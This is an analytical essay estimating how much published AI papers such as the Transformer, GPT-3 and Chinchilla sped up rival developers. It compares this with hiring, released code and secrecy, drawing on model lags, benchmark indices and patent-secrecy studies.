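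The October 2020 paper is good evidence that OpenAI still believed its original advice then. It is harder to judge what the company learned over the next 17 months, because its GPT-4 report gives neither the model's size nor the amount of training text. OpenAI had more reason than most to check its formulas, and would have needed to do so before a much larger training run.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and its early members included several people who had written the 2020 scaling paper. They knew the original experiments better than anybody at DeepMind and were well placed to find the mistakes, though they may also have had less reason to doubt their own result. This is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence because their expertise shows only that they could have rediscovered the Chinchilla result privately.

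### How hard rediscovery would have been

A university group could have paid for the measurement. One of Porian and colleagues' experiments with a fixed learning-rate schedule took 1.54 × 10²⁰ operations, about a two-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and the search for good settings took 2.04 × 10²⁰. At the 2022 prices in Cottier's cost model, the two together would have cost about $3,000 on chips running at 30% of their full speed.

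These figures come from work done with hindsight. Porian and colleagues knew which answer they were looking for, used training methods that other developers had since improved, and made over 900 training runs. A company about to commit millions of dollars in 2021 would also have wanted evidence from larger models. Training one model at each of DeepMind's nine fixed compute budgets takes a total of 5.1 × 10²¹ operations. Training ten sizes at each budget would have taken about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, which is expensive for a university but affordable for any company planning a model like Gopher.

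OpenAI's advice stood for 26 months before DeepMind corrected it, so even an inexpensive discovery can come late. One discovery in 26 months suggests an even chance that somebody will make it within about 18 months. A single case is poor evidence for such a rate, and the chance was probably rising, because splitting compute wrongly between model size and training data became more expensive as models grew. A reasonable estimate is an even chance of rediscovery within 6 to 18 months of March 2022.

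### What remains of the rule today

Touvron and colleagues objected in 2023 that Chinchilla's rule ignores the compute needed to run the finished model. They noted that the rule calls for about 200 billion training tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

Under the corrected formula, a model with half as many parameters as Chinchilla would reach the same loss if trained on about 3.65 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, or 1.8 × 10²³ extra operations. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model would use 70 billion fewer operations per token. After about 2.5 trillion tokens, this saving would offset the extra training compute. A popular service can process that many tokens, but a research model with few users may never do so.

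Other developers soon followed Meta. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) lists Falcon, MPT and several other models that used the same approach. It describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 627 billion tokens, where the rule would have called for 54 billion. *TinyLlama* (2024) went much further, with 1.1 billion parameters and up to 3 trillion tokens, about 2,700 per parameter. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 75 times the amount under the rule. The model's performance was still improving at that point. Companies that sell access to their largest models often keep the sizes and token counts secret, so outsiders can't check how far those models depart from the rule.

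The rule is still a reference point, and Porian and colleagues list several studies that build on it to account for running costs or a shortage of text. Researchers still disagree about the exact ratio. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found a power of 0.58 for one collection and attributed it to better text, but Porian and colleagues got close to 0.5 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek had used some of the text more than once. Developers also still use DeepMind's method of training many small models at fixed budgets. *Deep Learning for Physicists* treats the ability to predict the results of large training runs from small ones as the main reason scaling laws became influential.

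### How much time the paper saved

According to the corrected constants, the rule cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.6 for a developer that had copied GPT-3's proportions and about 3 for one that had copied Megatron-Turing NLG's. Without the rule, a rival whose compute and other methods kept improving at the usual rates would have made up these factors in 2.5 to 5.5 months. Rediscovering the rule would probably have taken longer, so the exact date of rediscovery matters little. Averaging over the possible dates gives a speed-up of two to five months. DeepMind's original constants imply a larger reduction in compute and would raise the top of the range to about six months.

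A rival with a fixed budget could rely only on better methods, so it would have needed 6 to 13 months to make up the same factors, which puts its average speed-up at 4 to 10 months. These estimates leave out running costs and what rivals learned from Chinchilla authors who later founded their own companies. A company that served a model of Chinchilla's size instead of Gopher's cut the compute per token by three quarters, so commercial rivals may have benefited more from the money saved than from the time saved.

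## How to separate the paper from hiring, code and leaks

Besides reading papers, rivals learn by hiring each other's researchers, downloading released code and data, trying out each other's products, and talking to friends at other laboratories. If a former Google employee had told OpenAI about the Transformer, withholding the paper would have delayed OpenAI very little. Each route tends to leave different evidence, and for the Transformer and Chinchilla the evidence is good enough to rule out hiring the authors as the main way rivals learned about them.

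### What evidence each route leaves

| Route | What it adds to a paper | Evidence a paper wouldn't leave |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Judgement, and experience of what failed | Progress speeds up when the person arrives, whatever the publication date |
| Released code and data | A working program and cleaned text | The rival's software or training set contains the released files, sometimes with the same mistakes |
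| Public products | A demonstration anyone can try | Interest rises when the product opens, or the rival's model repeats its stock phrases |
| Informal talk | Rumours and practical advice | Work starts before publication, and no new employee explains it |

A rival that learned from a paper can't have started before the paper came out, unless it saw a draft. Its model's settings also often match the published ones, including arbitrary choices that two groups would be unlikely to make independently. The effects of the GPT-3 paper and the GPT-3 service are hard to separate this way, because the service opened within weeks of the paper and attracted far more publicity.

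Informal talk is the hardest route to trace. Stella Biderman told Cottier that before EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B, the group spent a lot of time asking researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for advice. Nobody could have worked this out from the finished model. At least two developers at leading laboratories agreed with Cottier that unpublished information sometimes passes between colleagues at different companies, though he kept no record of his conversations with them.

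Theft seems to have played no part by 2022. Two people who worked on security at Anthropic couldn't think of a real case of a stolen language model, though one pointed out that companies might keep such a theft quiet.

### Where the authors went

The table shows whether rivals' teams included authors of the papers they built on.

| Rival's model | Date | Earlier paper | Its authors on the rival's team |
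|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, OpenAI | June 2018 | Transformer | None |
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | Transformer | None |
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2020 | GPT-3 | None, but one former OpenAI researcher |
| HyperCLOVA, Naver | May 2021 | GPT-3 | None |
| 52-billion-parameter model, Anthropic | December 2021 | GPT-3 | Eight |
| LLaMA, Meta | February 2023 | Chinchilla | None |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral | September 2023 | Chinchilla | At least one |

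The Transformer paper's eight authors left Google over more than six years. Illia Polosukhin left in early 2017, before the paper came out, and founded NEAR, now a blockchain company. Aidan Gomez left in September 2019 to found Cohere, which makes language software for businesses. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in mid-2021. Most of the others also started companies. Axios' *Investing in the "AI mafias"* (2023) lists Adept, Character.AI and Inceptive. Llion Jones was the last to leave, in 2023.

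OpenAI built three generations of GPT before it hired any of the Transformer's eight inventors, the first of whom was Kaiser. Google still employed seven of them when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and six when it published GPT-3. According to Advisor Perspectives (2023), Google took a long time to use the Transformer in its translation service. So OpenAI was able to catch up without hiring the inventors, and employing them evidently wasn't enough to keep Google ahead.

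The scaling-law and GPT-3 authors moved sooner. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project, which became Anthropic. A forum discussion, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, names several of the others, including Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, and uses LinkedIn profiles to date some departures to between December and February. DeepMind had already finished training Gopher, so it can't have learned how to build that model from Anthropic's founders.

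But DeepMind had another source in Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, when OpenAI may just have finished training GPT-3. DeepMind began enlarging its language models soon afterwards. Irving said his colleagues wanted the models for research on communicating with AI systems and keeping them aligned with human aims, which would have been a reason to build them even without inside knowledge. The timing is therefore consistent with either learning from Irving or deciding independently. A comparison of author lists would miss this connection because Irving didn't co-write the GPT-3 paper.

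Arthur Mensch, one of the Chinchilla paper's main authors, left DeepMind in 2023 and co-founded the French AI company Mistral that spring. Meta had already published LLaMA in February, so it didn't learn Chinchilla's rule through Mistral. Mensch's two co-founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta, so Mistral would have known the rule even without him.

Hiring may matter more today. Noam Shazeer returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* reports that he moved to OpenAI in June 2026. Fortune (2026) describes a stream of other researchers leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI and Anthropic. These moves came far too late to have spread the Transformer or Chinchilla's rule. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* suggests that companies are now paying for judgement about which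 ideas to pursue, experience with very large experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists.

### Published settings and unpublished code

OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters, and Cottier estimates that this saved anyone copying the model 8% of the total compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 20%. He started from the share of a project's compute used to search for good settings. A researcher at an industry laboratory put it at about 10%, while Cottier's own intuition was 35%. He gave the researcher's estimate three times as much weight as his own, which yields 16%. He then halved this figure because, without GPT-3's settings, a developer could have started from those of similar models. For a project like Meta's OPT-175B, he puts the saving at $440,000.

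If a rival's compute and methods both improve at the usual rates, an 8% saving puts it only about two weeks ahead, and a 20% saving about five weeks. Cottier's separate guess for EleutherAI, which used GPT-3's settings because it couldn't afford its own search, is also two weeks, with an interval of zero to six.

OpenAI did not release its GPT-3 training code. Cottier estimates that the code would have saved EleutherAI two months (interval one to six months) and Meta two weeks (one to six weeks). EleutherAI's volunteers, most of them working far less than full time, had spent more than a year on their own code. Meta had experienced engineers, and its project log covers only about 11 weeks. Cottier guessed both figures from the length of the projects, but the difference between them is plausible. Released code most helps groups that would struggle to write their own, and those groups are rarely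 close to the frontier.

Released data helped in a similar way. Cottier thinks the lack of a suitable collection of text delayed EleutherAI by four weeks. EleutherAI built and published its own, the Pile. Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B, which Cottier thinks may have saved Meta more than a week. He is 90% confident that code released a year or more after a model speeds up the leading developers' later models by no more than a month, because those developers already have equivalent code.

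### Training tools, chips and skill

Rivals got more help from general tools than from the code for any particular model. Training a model the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores corrections and running averages along with the parameters. A model of GPT-3's size therefore needs about 2.8 terabytes, but NVIDIA's A100 chip holds at most 80 gigabytes. The developer has to spread the model over at least 35 chips and keep them all busy, which is hard to program.

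Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA released in September 2019, can divide the calculations within a layer among several chips, place different layers on different chips, and run copies of the whole model on different text. In April 2021 NVIDIA researchers explained how to combine the three methods on thousands of chips. Microsoft's DeepSpeed saves memory by dividing the running averages among the chips instead of storing a full set on each one. The developers of Jurassic-1, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM used both tools, and Meta used Megatron-LM for OPT-175B. A student who had copied GPT-2 told Toby Shevlane that a high-school student could do it with Megatron's code and enough money.

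These tools shorten the time between a paper and a rival's model, so people can easily credit the paper for NVIDIA's work. If a rival had the chips and would have used the tools anyway, the paper doesn't deserve credit for the time they saved. NVIDIA released Megatron-LM eight months before the GPT-3 paper and had its own reason to do so, since the software encourages people to buy its chips. OpenAI's example may have influenced the 2021 improvements. Google and DeepMind used different tools, so NVIDIA's can't explain their progress.

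Even with good tools, most organisations couldn't build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concludes that the biggest obstacle was access to compute, followed by engineering skill. He estimates that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries, with an interval of 64 to 98%. But salaries don't fully reflect how hard it was to find suitable people. Cottier thinks that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more, and that about 40% of its members had to specialise in running the training efficiently.

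Skill also reduces the compute a project needs. In Cottier's cost model, a leading laboratory needs about a quarter of the compute an inexperienced team does, because it makes fewer trial runs and uses its chips better. That saving is worth about seven months by the usual conversion, compared with two weeks for the published hyperparameters. So an experienced engineer can help a new team far more than those settings can.

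Cottier ranked compute and skill as the main obstacles for rivals, but most of the projects he studied began after OpenAI had published the GPT-3 paper, when, he says, no major insight was still missing. His ranking therefore doesn't show that ideas hardly mattered, or what would have held rivals back without the paper.

### A rival without authors and a rival founded by them

Naver built HyperCLOVA without anyone from the GPT-3 team. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), whose authors all worked for Naver or a related company, describes versions of up to 82 billion parameters. Naver used GPT-3's design and chose model sizes to fill the gap between OpenAI's 13- and 175-billion-parameter versions. At six sizes that nearly match GPT-3's, HyperCLOVA's learning rates are identical to those in the GPT-3 paper. A demonstration of GPT-3 couldn't have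 supplied those numbers, so Naver was clearly working from the paper.

Naver needed more than the GPT-3 paper to build its model. It also used Megatron-LM and 1,024 A100 chips. Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, so Naver collected 561 billion tokens of its own, about half of them from blogs. Kim and colleagues trained the 82-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days. That is about 20% of the chips' theoretical speed, assuming all of them were running, compared with 38% for EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and 46% for Google's PaLM. Naver had enough chips to make up for the lower efficiency, and at the same rate it could have completed a run as large as GPT-3's in about two months.

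*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes Anthropic's early models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. Eight of its 22 authors had co-written the GPT-3 paper, and five of those eight had also co-written OpenAI's January 2020 paper on scaling laws. Each model was trained on 400 billion tokens, so the largest took about 1.25 × 10²³ operations to train, 40% of GPT-3's total. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.03 for that model and 2.01 for GPT-3. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue, lists nothing new in the architecture or pretraining of Anthropic's models and calls them similar to GPT-3.

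Anthropic published these results about 11 months after OpenAI announced the departures. Naver announced HyperCLOVA 12 months after the GPT-3 paper and seven months after it brought in its supercomputers. First-hand knowledge of GPT-3 therefore didn't produce an obviously faster result. But Anthropic's founders had to set up a company first, and they may have trained the models well before publishing, since their paper is about making models helpful and harmless. The dates are too rough to show how much time the founders' experience saved.

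Anthropic and Naver show why one figure for the GPT-3 paper can't fit every rival. Anthropic's founders would have known how to build GPT-3 even if OpenAI had published nothing, though trade secret law might have made them more cautious about using what they knew. As a source of technical knowledge, the paper saved them almost no time. Naver had nobody with that knowledge. Without the paper, it would have had to work out the model's size and settings itself or wait for someone else to publish them.

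### How much of the effect belongs to the papers

The paper's effect is easiest to isolate in Meta's use of Chinchilla's rule. DeepMind released only the paper, and none of the Chinchilla authors worked on LLaMA. Unless researchers shared the rule privately, Meta could have learned it only from the paper or from people who had read it. The paper therefore accounts for nearly all of the estimated speedup of two to five months.

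Nearly all of OpenAI's gain from the Transformer also came from the published paper. Google released code with it, but a company with good engineers would have lost only weeks by writing its own, judging by Cottier's estimates for the much larger GPT-3.

If Google had kept the Transformer secret, the central idea could still have leaked. It fits in a sentence, and a rival could have tested it on one machine. With a 50% chance each year that somebody would rediscover it, the average speed-up would be 8–12 months. Adding a 20% chance each year that OpenAI would hear of it from a new employee or a friend at Google would reduce that to 7–11 months, and a 50% chance would reduce it to 6–8. Nobody knows the real probability of a leak, but it would have to be quite high to change the estimate much.

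Separating out other influences reduces the estimate for the GPT-3 paper the most, because Cottier's six-month speedup for DeepMind includes more than the paper's effect. DeepMind was already enlarging its models, so it would probably have guessed from the service alone that OpenAI had done the same. Perhaps two to four of the six months are due to the paper. Naver and AI21 Labs needed the paper's technical details more, so it is reasonable to attribute about half of their 6 to 18 months to it, though this is little better than a guess.

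## How fast rivals caught up with results that were kept secret

OpenAI published GPT-3's design and settings but kept most details of GPT-4 (March 2023) and its reasoning model o1 (September 2024) secret. Rivals needed roughly a year to match GPT-4 and four to six months to match o1. A year also passed between the GPT-3 paper and a rival's announcement of a comparable model. But by 2023 rivals had far more money, a large body of published work to build on, and access to the models they were trying to match, which may have offset the effect of secrecy. Evidence from American patents, where the law changed how long inventions stayed secret, suggests that disclosure speeds up other people's work.

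### What OpenAI withheld and what it revealed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data set or training method, citing competition and safety. It did confirm that GPT-4 is a Transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then refined using human feedback. Rivals already knew these techniques.

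OpenAI was more open about GPT-4's results. The model scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam it scored in the top tenth of candidates, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI said that GPT-4's ability in exams seemed to come mainly from the initial training on text and that human feedback hardly affected it. OpenAI had also predicted GPT-4's results on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. A rival could conclude that larger training runs still improved results, but could not tell how large GPT-4's had been.

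OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. In the announcement, OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not disclose the training algorithm, the practice problems or the amount of compute there. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full chain of thought.

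OpenAI withheld the methods behind GPT-4 and o1 but showed publicly that they worked. The two releases therefore test the effect of keeping a method secret, which is a much weaker form of secrecy than hiding the result altogether, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year.

### When rivals matched GPT-4 and o1

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares OpenAI's models with rivals' later ones on this index.

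| OpenAI model and score | Rival model | Released | Score | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023: 126.0 | Claude 2, Anthropic | July 2023 | 119.5 | 4 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google | May 2024 | 127.3 | 14 |
| | Llama 3.1-405B, Meta | July 2024 | 129.1 | 16 |
| o1-preview, September 2024: 136.0 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.9 | 4 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Google | January 2025 | 136.4 | 4 |
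| o1, December 2024: 142.8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic | February 2025 | 142.0 | 2 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | March 2025 | 145.1 | 3 |
| | Qwen3-235B, Alibaba | July 2025 | 145.8 | 7 |

The scores have wide margins of error, from 121.5 to 134.0 for GPT-4 and from 116.0 to 126.7 for Claude 2, so a lenient test might count Claude 2 as a match after only four months. *WeirdML*, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, gives a clearer result. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an essay based on that benchmark, describes Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, as a significant advance over GPT-4, which puts the lag at no more than 12 months. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, three months before it released the version in the table, which also suggests a lag of about a year.

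How long rivals took to catch up with o1 depends on the starting date. OpenAI described the approach in September 2024 and released the full model in December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro surpassed the full o1 six months after the September description. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone could download, beat the preview version of o1 four months after that description but scored about three points below the full model. R1 had also not fully caught up according to the WeirdML essay.

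These are all public release dates. A rival may have had a comparable model earlier, as DeepMind did after GPT-3, so the lags could be longer than the time rivals needed to catch up.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Lags measured for only a few famous models depend a lot on chance. Epoch AI also estimates the average lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers of leading closed models now publish little about how they build them, so this lag roughly indicates how long a lead lasts when the methods behind it are mostly secret.

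For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random samples of the test results. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

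Using this method, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from January to May 2026. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, rather than just be statistically close, the 2026 figure rises to six months.

Under the stricter test, for example, Kimi K2.6 was already five months behind the best closed models when the Chinese company Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, a level no closed model had reached until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on 18 November 2025. After Kimi K2.6 came out, the lag grew by one day every day until a better open-weight model appeared.

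The average difference in scores during those months of 2026 was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement, which also suggests that four months understates how far behind the open-weight models were.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its method may understate the lag. Open-weight models do worse on private tests, which suggests that their developers tune them more heavily for public ones, and closed laboratories sometimes keep their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. That would put the 2026 lag at nearly eight months. But private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which run the models badly.

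Other measures fall within the same range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after a lag of 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

The lag grew by about a month while laboratories were publishing less, but this is weak evidence that secrecy slows rivals. The 2026 figure covers only five months, and the difference is smaller than the effect of changing the test. The groups also don't separate publishers from rivals. For example, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and it didn't need a paper to learn its own methods.

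### What the lags can and can't show

When a developer withholds a result, it's unknown how much sooner a rival would have caught up with a published paper, but the time saved can't be longer than the time the rival took without one. If OpenAI had published o1's method in September 2024, DeepSeek could have reached the preview's level at most four months sooner. If DeepSeek had needed two months to build and test the model even with full instructions, the most it could have saved is two months.

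Secrecy about GPT-4 delayed rivals by at most about a year, less the time it takes to train such a model. Much of that year probably had little to do with missing knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 67 times as many as GPT-3. In July 2023 Meta's largest Llama 2 model took 8.1 × 10²³. A year later Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵, 47 times as many. Meta beat GPT-4 after greatly increasing its spending, and it would have had to buy the chips even if OpenAI had published everything.

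That explanation fits Google less well. PaLM, which Google finished in November 2021, took about an eighth of GPT-4's training compute. At the usual growth in training compute of 4.1-fold a year, Google could have matched GPT-4's by about May 2023, two months after OpenAI announced the model. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, nine months after it could have matched that compute. Some of the delay may therefore be due to things OpenAI knew and Google didn't, though training, testing and reorganising Google's laboratories also took time.

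Compute was much less of an obstacle to matching o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about 6% more than DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had released less than a month before. The added compute raised the score from 133.1 to 139.9. A company with a good ordinary model could try many versions of the method with little compute, so R1's short lag is better evidence of how easy the idea was to test than of the value of papers in general.

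Rivals also knew which methods to try. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists the best earlier result on each test, and for school mathematics it was 87.3%, from a version of Chinchilla trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers had therefore published work combining language models, mathematics and reinforcement learning before March 2023. When OpenAI announced o1, rivals learned that the combination worked far better than most had realised. DeepSeek worked out the missing method with the help of that public demonstration and years of published research. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, rivals would have had neither the demonstration nor the same body of research.

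Later rivals can also train on a closed model's answers. This process, called distillation, transfers some of the stronger model's ability without revealing how its developer produced it. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model by training versions of Meta's and Alibaba's models on R1's output. A company that distills a rival's model has little reason to admit it. OpenAI made o1 harder to distill by hiding its full reasoning, so rivals could copy the answers and summaries but not the steps in between.

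Kimi K2.5 shows how much such routes might matter. Moonshot released it less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored within two points of GPT-5, although Epoch AI estimates that it used about an eleventh of the training compute. If efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, an elevenfold saving should take 29 months. Moonshot may have learned OpenAI's methods from other people's papers, developed equivalent methods itself, trained on closed models' answers, or tuned its model for the tests. The estimate for GPT-5's compute, which Epoch AI labels speculative, could also be badly wrong.

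The lag also depends on the number of rivals, because it is measured to the first one that matches the result. Suppose each rival working alone has an even chance of matching a result within 12 months. If four rivals work independently, there is an even chance that at least one succeeds within three months, even though each works no faster. More companies were building large models in 2024 than in 2020, which may explain part of the fall in the lag from 12 months after GPT-3 to four months after o1. A paper could still have saved the slower rivals a lot of time.

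The lags are evidence that withholding a recipe delays a rival with enough compute by months rather than years, if the rival knows the recipe exists and the basic science is public. They don't show what would have happened if OpenAI, Google and DeepMind had withheld the basic science.

### Earlier publication of American patents

The change in American patent law avoids some of these problems, because inventors before and after it worked in similar conditions. Hegde and colleagues compared 316,563 US patents with their European twins, whose publication dates stayed the same. Besides the shorter wait for a first citation, they found that the US patents received 5.7% more citations over five years and 14.7% more over ten, relative to the twins. Citations by the patent's owner, who already knew about the invention, did not rise significantly, which supports the view that the extra citations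 reflect what other people learned.

Publication had the largest effects where secrecy had been strongest. The effects were larger in fields where the patent office had been slowest to grant patents, and in fields where more applicants opted out of early publication, presumably because they valued secrecy more. The effects were also larger when Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins as the comparison instead of European ones. American inventors were less likely to have read the Japanese versions, so this is closer to a comparison of publication with real secrecy. The result also supports Hegde and colleagues' claim that their main estimates are a lower bound.

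Earlier patent publication changed what companies worked on as well as how soon they did it. The most similar inventions became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors who saw a competitor's work stopped duplicating it. Companies whose patents came out about 16 months earlier than before also increased their research spending by 4%. A paper could similarly help AI developers avoid duplicate work and lead them to spend more on research.

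By the earlier estimate, first citations came eight to ten months sooner after the law moved publication forward by 18 to 24 months. Each month of earlier publication therefore brought follow-on work forward by roughly a third to just over half of a month. The rate for AI is probably higher, because developers follow their rivals' papers closely and usually face no legal claim for copying a method from them. Patent owners have legal rights against imitators, including a claim to royalties for use between publication and grant.

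### Wartime secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered that about 11,200 inventions be kept secret, including work on radar, codes and synthetic materials. Inventors who disclosed one risked up to two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to study what happens when outsiders can't learn about an invention.

Secret patents were more important on average than public ones, as NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* explains, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading. Gross therefore compared inventions that stayed secret for longer with those that stayed secret for less time. The patent office lifted almost all the remaining secrecy orders in November 1945, so an application from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for months. He measured each group against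 public patents from the same year and technical class.

Secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, and they received about 1.65 times as many citations. Neither patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public nor owners' citations of their own patents showed this pattern. The difference appeared in citations from patents that other inventors filed three to four years later, and then faded. Long secrecy had deprived the field of a generation of follow-on inventions, but it hadn't made people forget the originals.

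Long secrecy reduced patent citations only for companies that didn't work for the government's wartime research office. The office's contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may explain the difference. If so, secrecy does less damage among people who can still talk to each other. AI researchers who share a parent company or have friends at a competitor are in a similar position.

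Secrecy also seems to have worked. New technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common than other new words in published patents and books until 1945, when their use jumped. Their use might not have risen sooner even if outsiders had rediscovered the inventions, because those who applied for patents would probably have received secrecy orders too.

The wartime orders are a poor guide to AI for several reasons. Patents didn't have to cite earlier work until February 1947, so Gross couldn't see citations from before then. The orders also suspended the owner's patent rights and often prevented sales. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company. Competitors therefore had no product to examine and often no reason to think that one was possible. OpenAI couldn't sell access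 to o1 without showing everyone that it worked, so an AI company that withholds its papers but sells the model will probably delay its rivals less.

### What the laboratories decided to hold back

AI laboratories know more than outsiders about what their rivals lack, so their decisions about what to publish are evidence too. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company. The Washington Post revealed this in May 2023, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* quotes the opening of its report. Dean's staff had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. According to the Post, he said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now publish only after it had turned the work into products.

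DeepMind introduced more formal rules. A Financial Times report from April 2025, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

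A six-month embargo makes sense only if DeepMind thinks rivals wouldn't find most of these results almost immediately. If a rival has the compute it needs and an even chance of rediscovering a result within 12 months, the central guess for the Transformer, a six-month embargo delays it by five months on average. If it has an even chance within four months, the average delay is a little under four months. The patent study's ratio of delay to secrecy would give a delay of only two to three months.

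However, DeepMind had other reasons to hold papers back. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also blocked papers that showed Google's models doing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Neither kind would teach a rival much about building a better model. A former researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* said that DeepMind now cares more about products and less about sharing results for the public good. The rules therefore show that managers thought publishing could hurt the company, but the harm includes embarrassment and lost sales as well as faster rivals.

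Dean's explanation that OpenAI kept up by reading Google's papers also suited Google, because it made Google's failure to build the product first look like the result of misplaced generosity. The explanation is probably true of the Transformer, but it leaves out how slow Google was to build larger models.

Anthropic gave a different reason for keeping results secret. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it said that it generally doesn't publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It also said that it is careful about demonstrating new abilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Refusing to publish also protects a company's business, but holding back a finished product costs a young company money, so the delay is stronger evidence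 that Anthropic sincerely believed what it said. It doesn't show that the belief is correct, but the company's founders had worked on GPT-3, and they treated a public demonstration as enough to speed up rivals, even without a paper.

By early 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all concluded that some papers help competitors enough to be worth withholding. None of them has published an estimate of how many months of lead this gains. Google's later record suggests that the advantage is small compared with other factors that determine who leads. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 model outperformed all rivals in late 2025, but that by August 2026 the company's models were no longer competitive with the best American ones on tests of intelligence and coding. Gemini 3.5 Pro had by then missed release dates in June and mid-July, and delays like these can cancel out the time a company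 gains by withholding a paper for six months.
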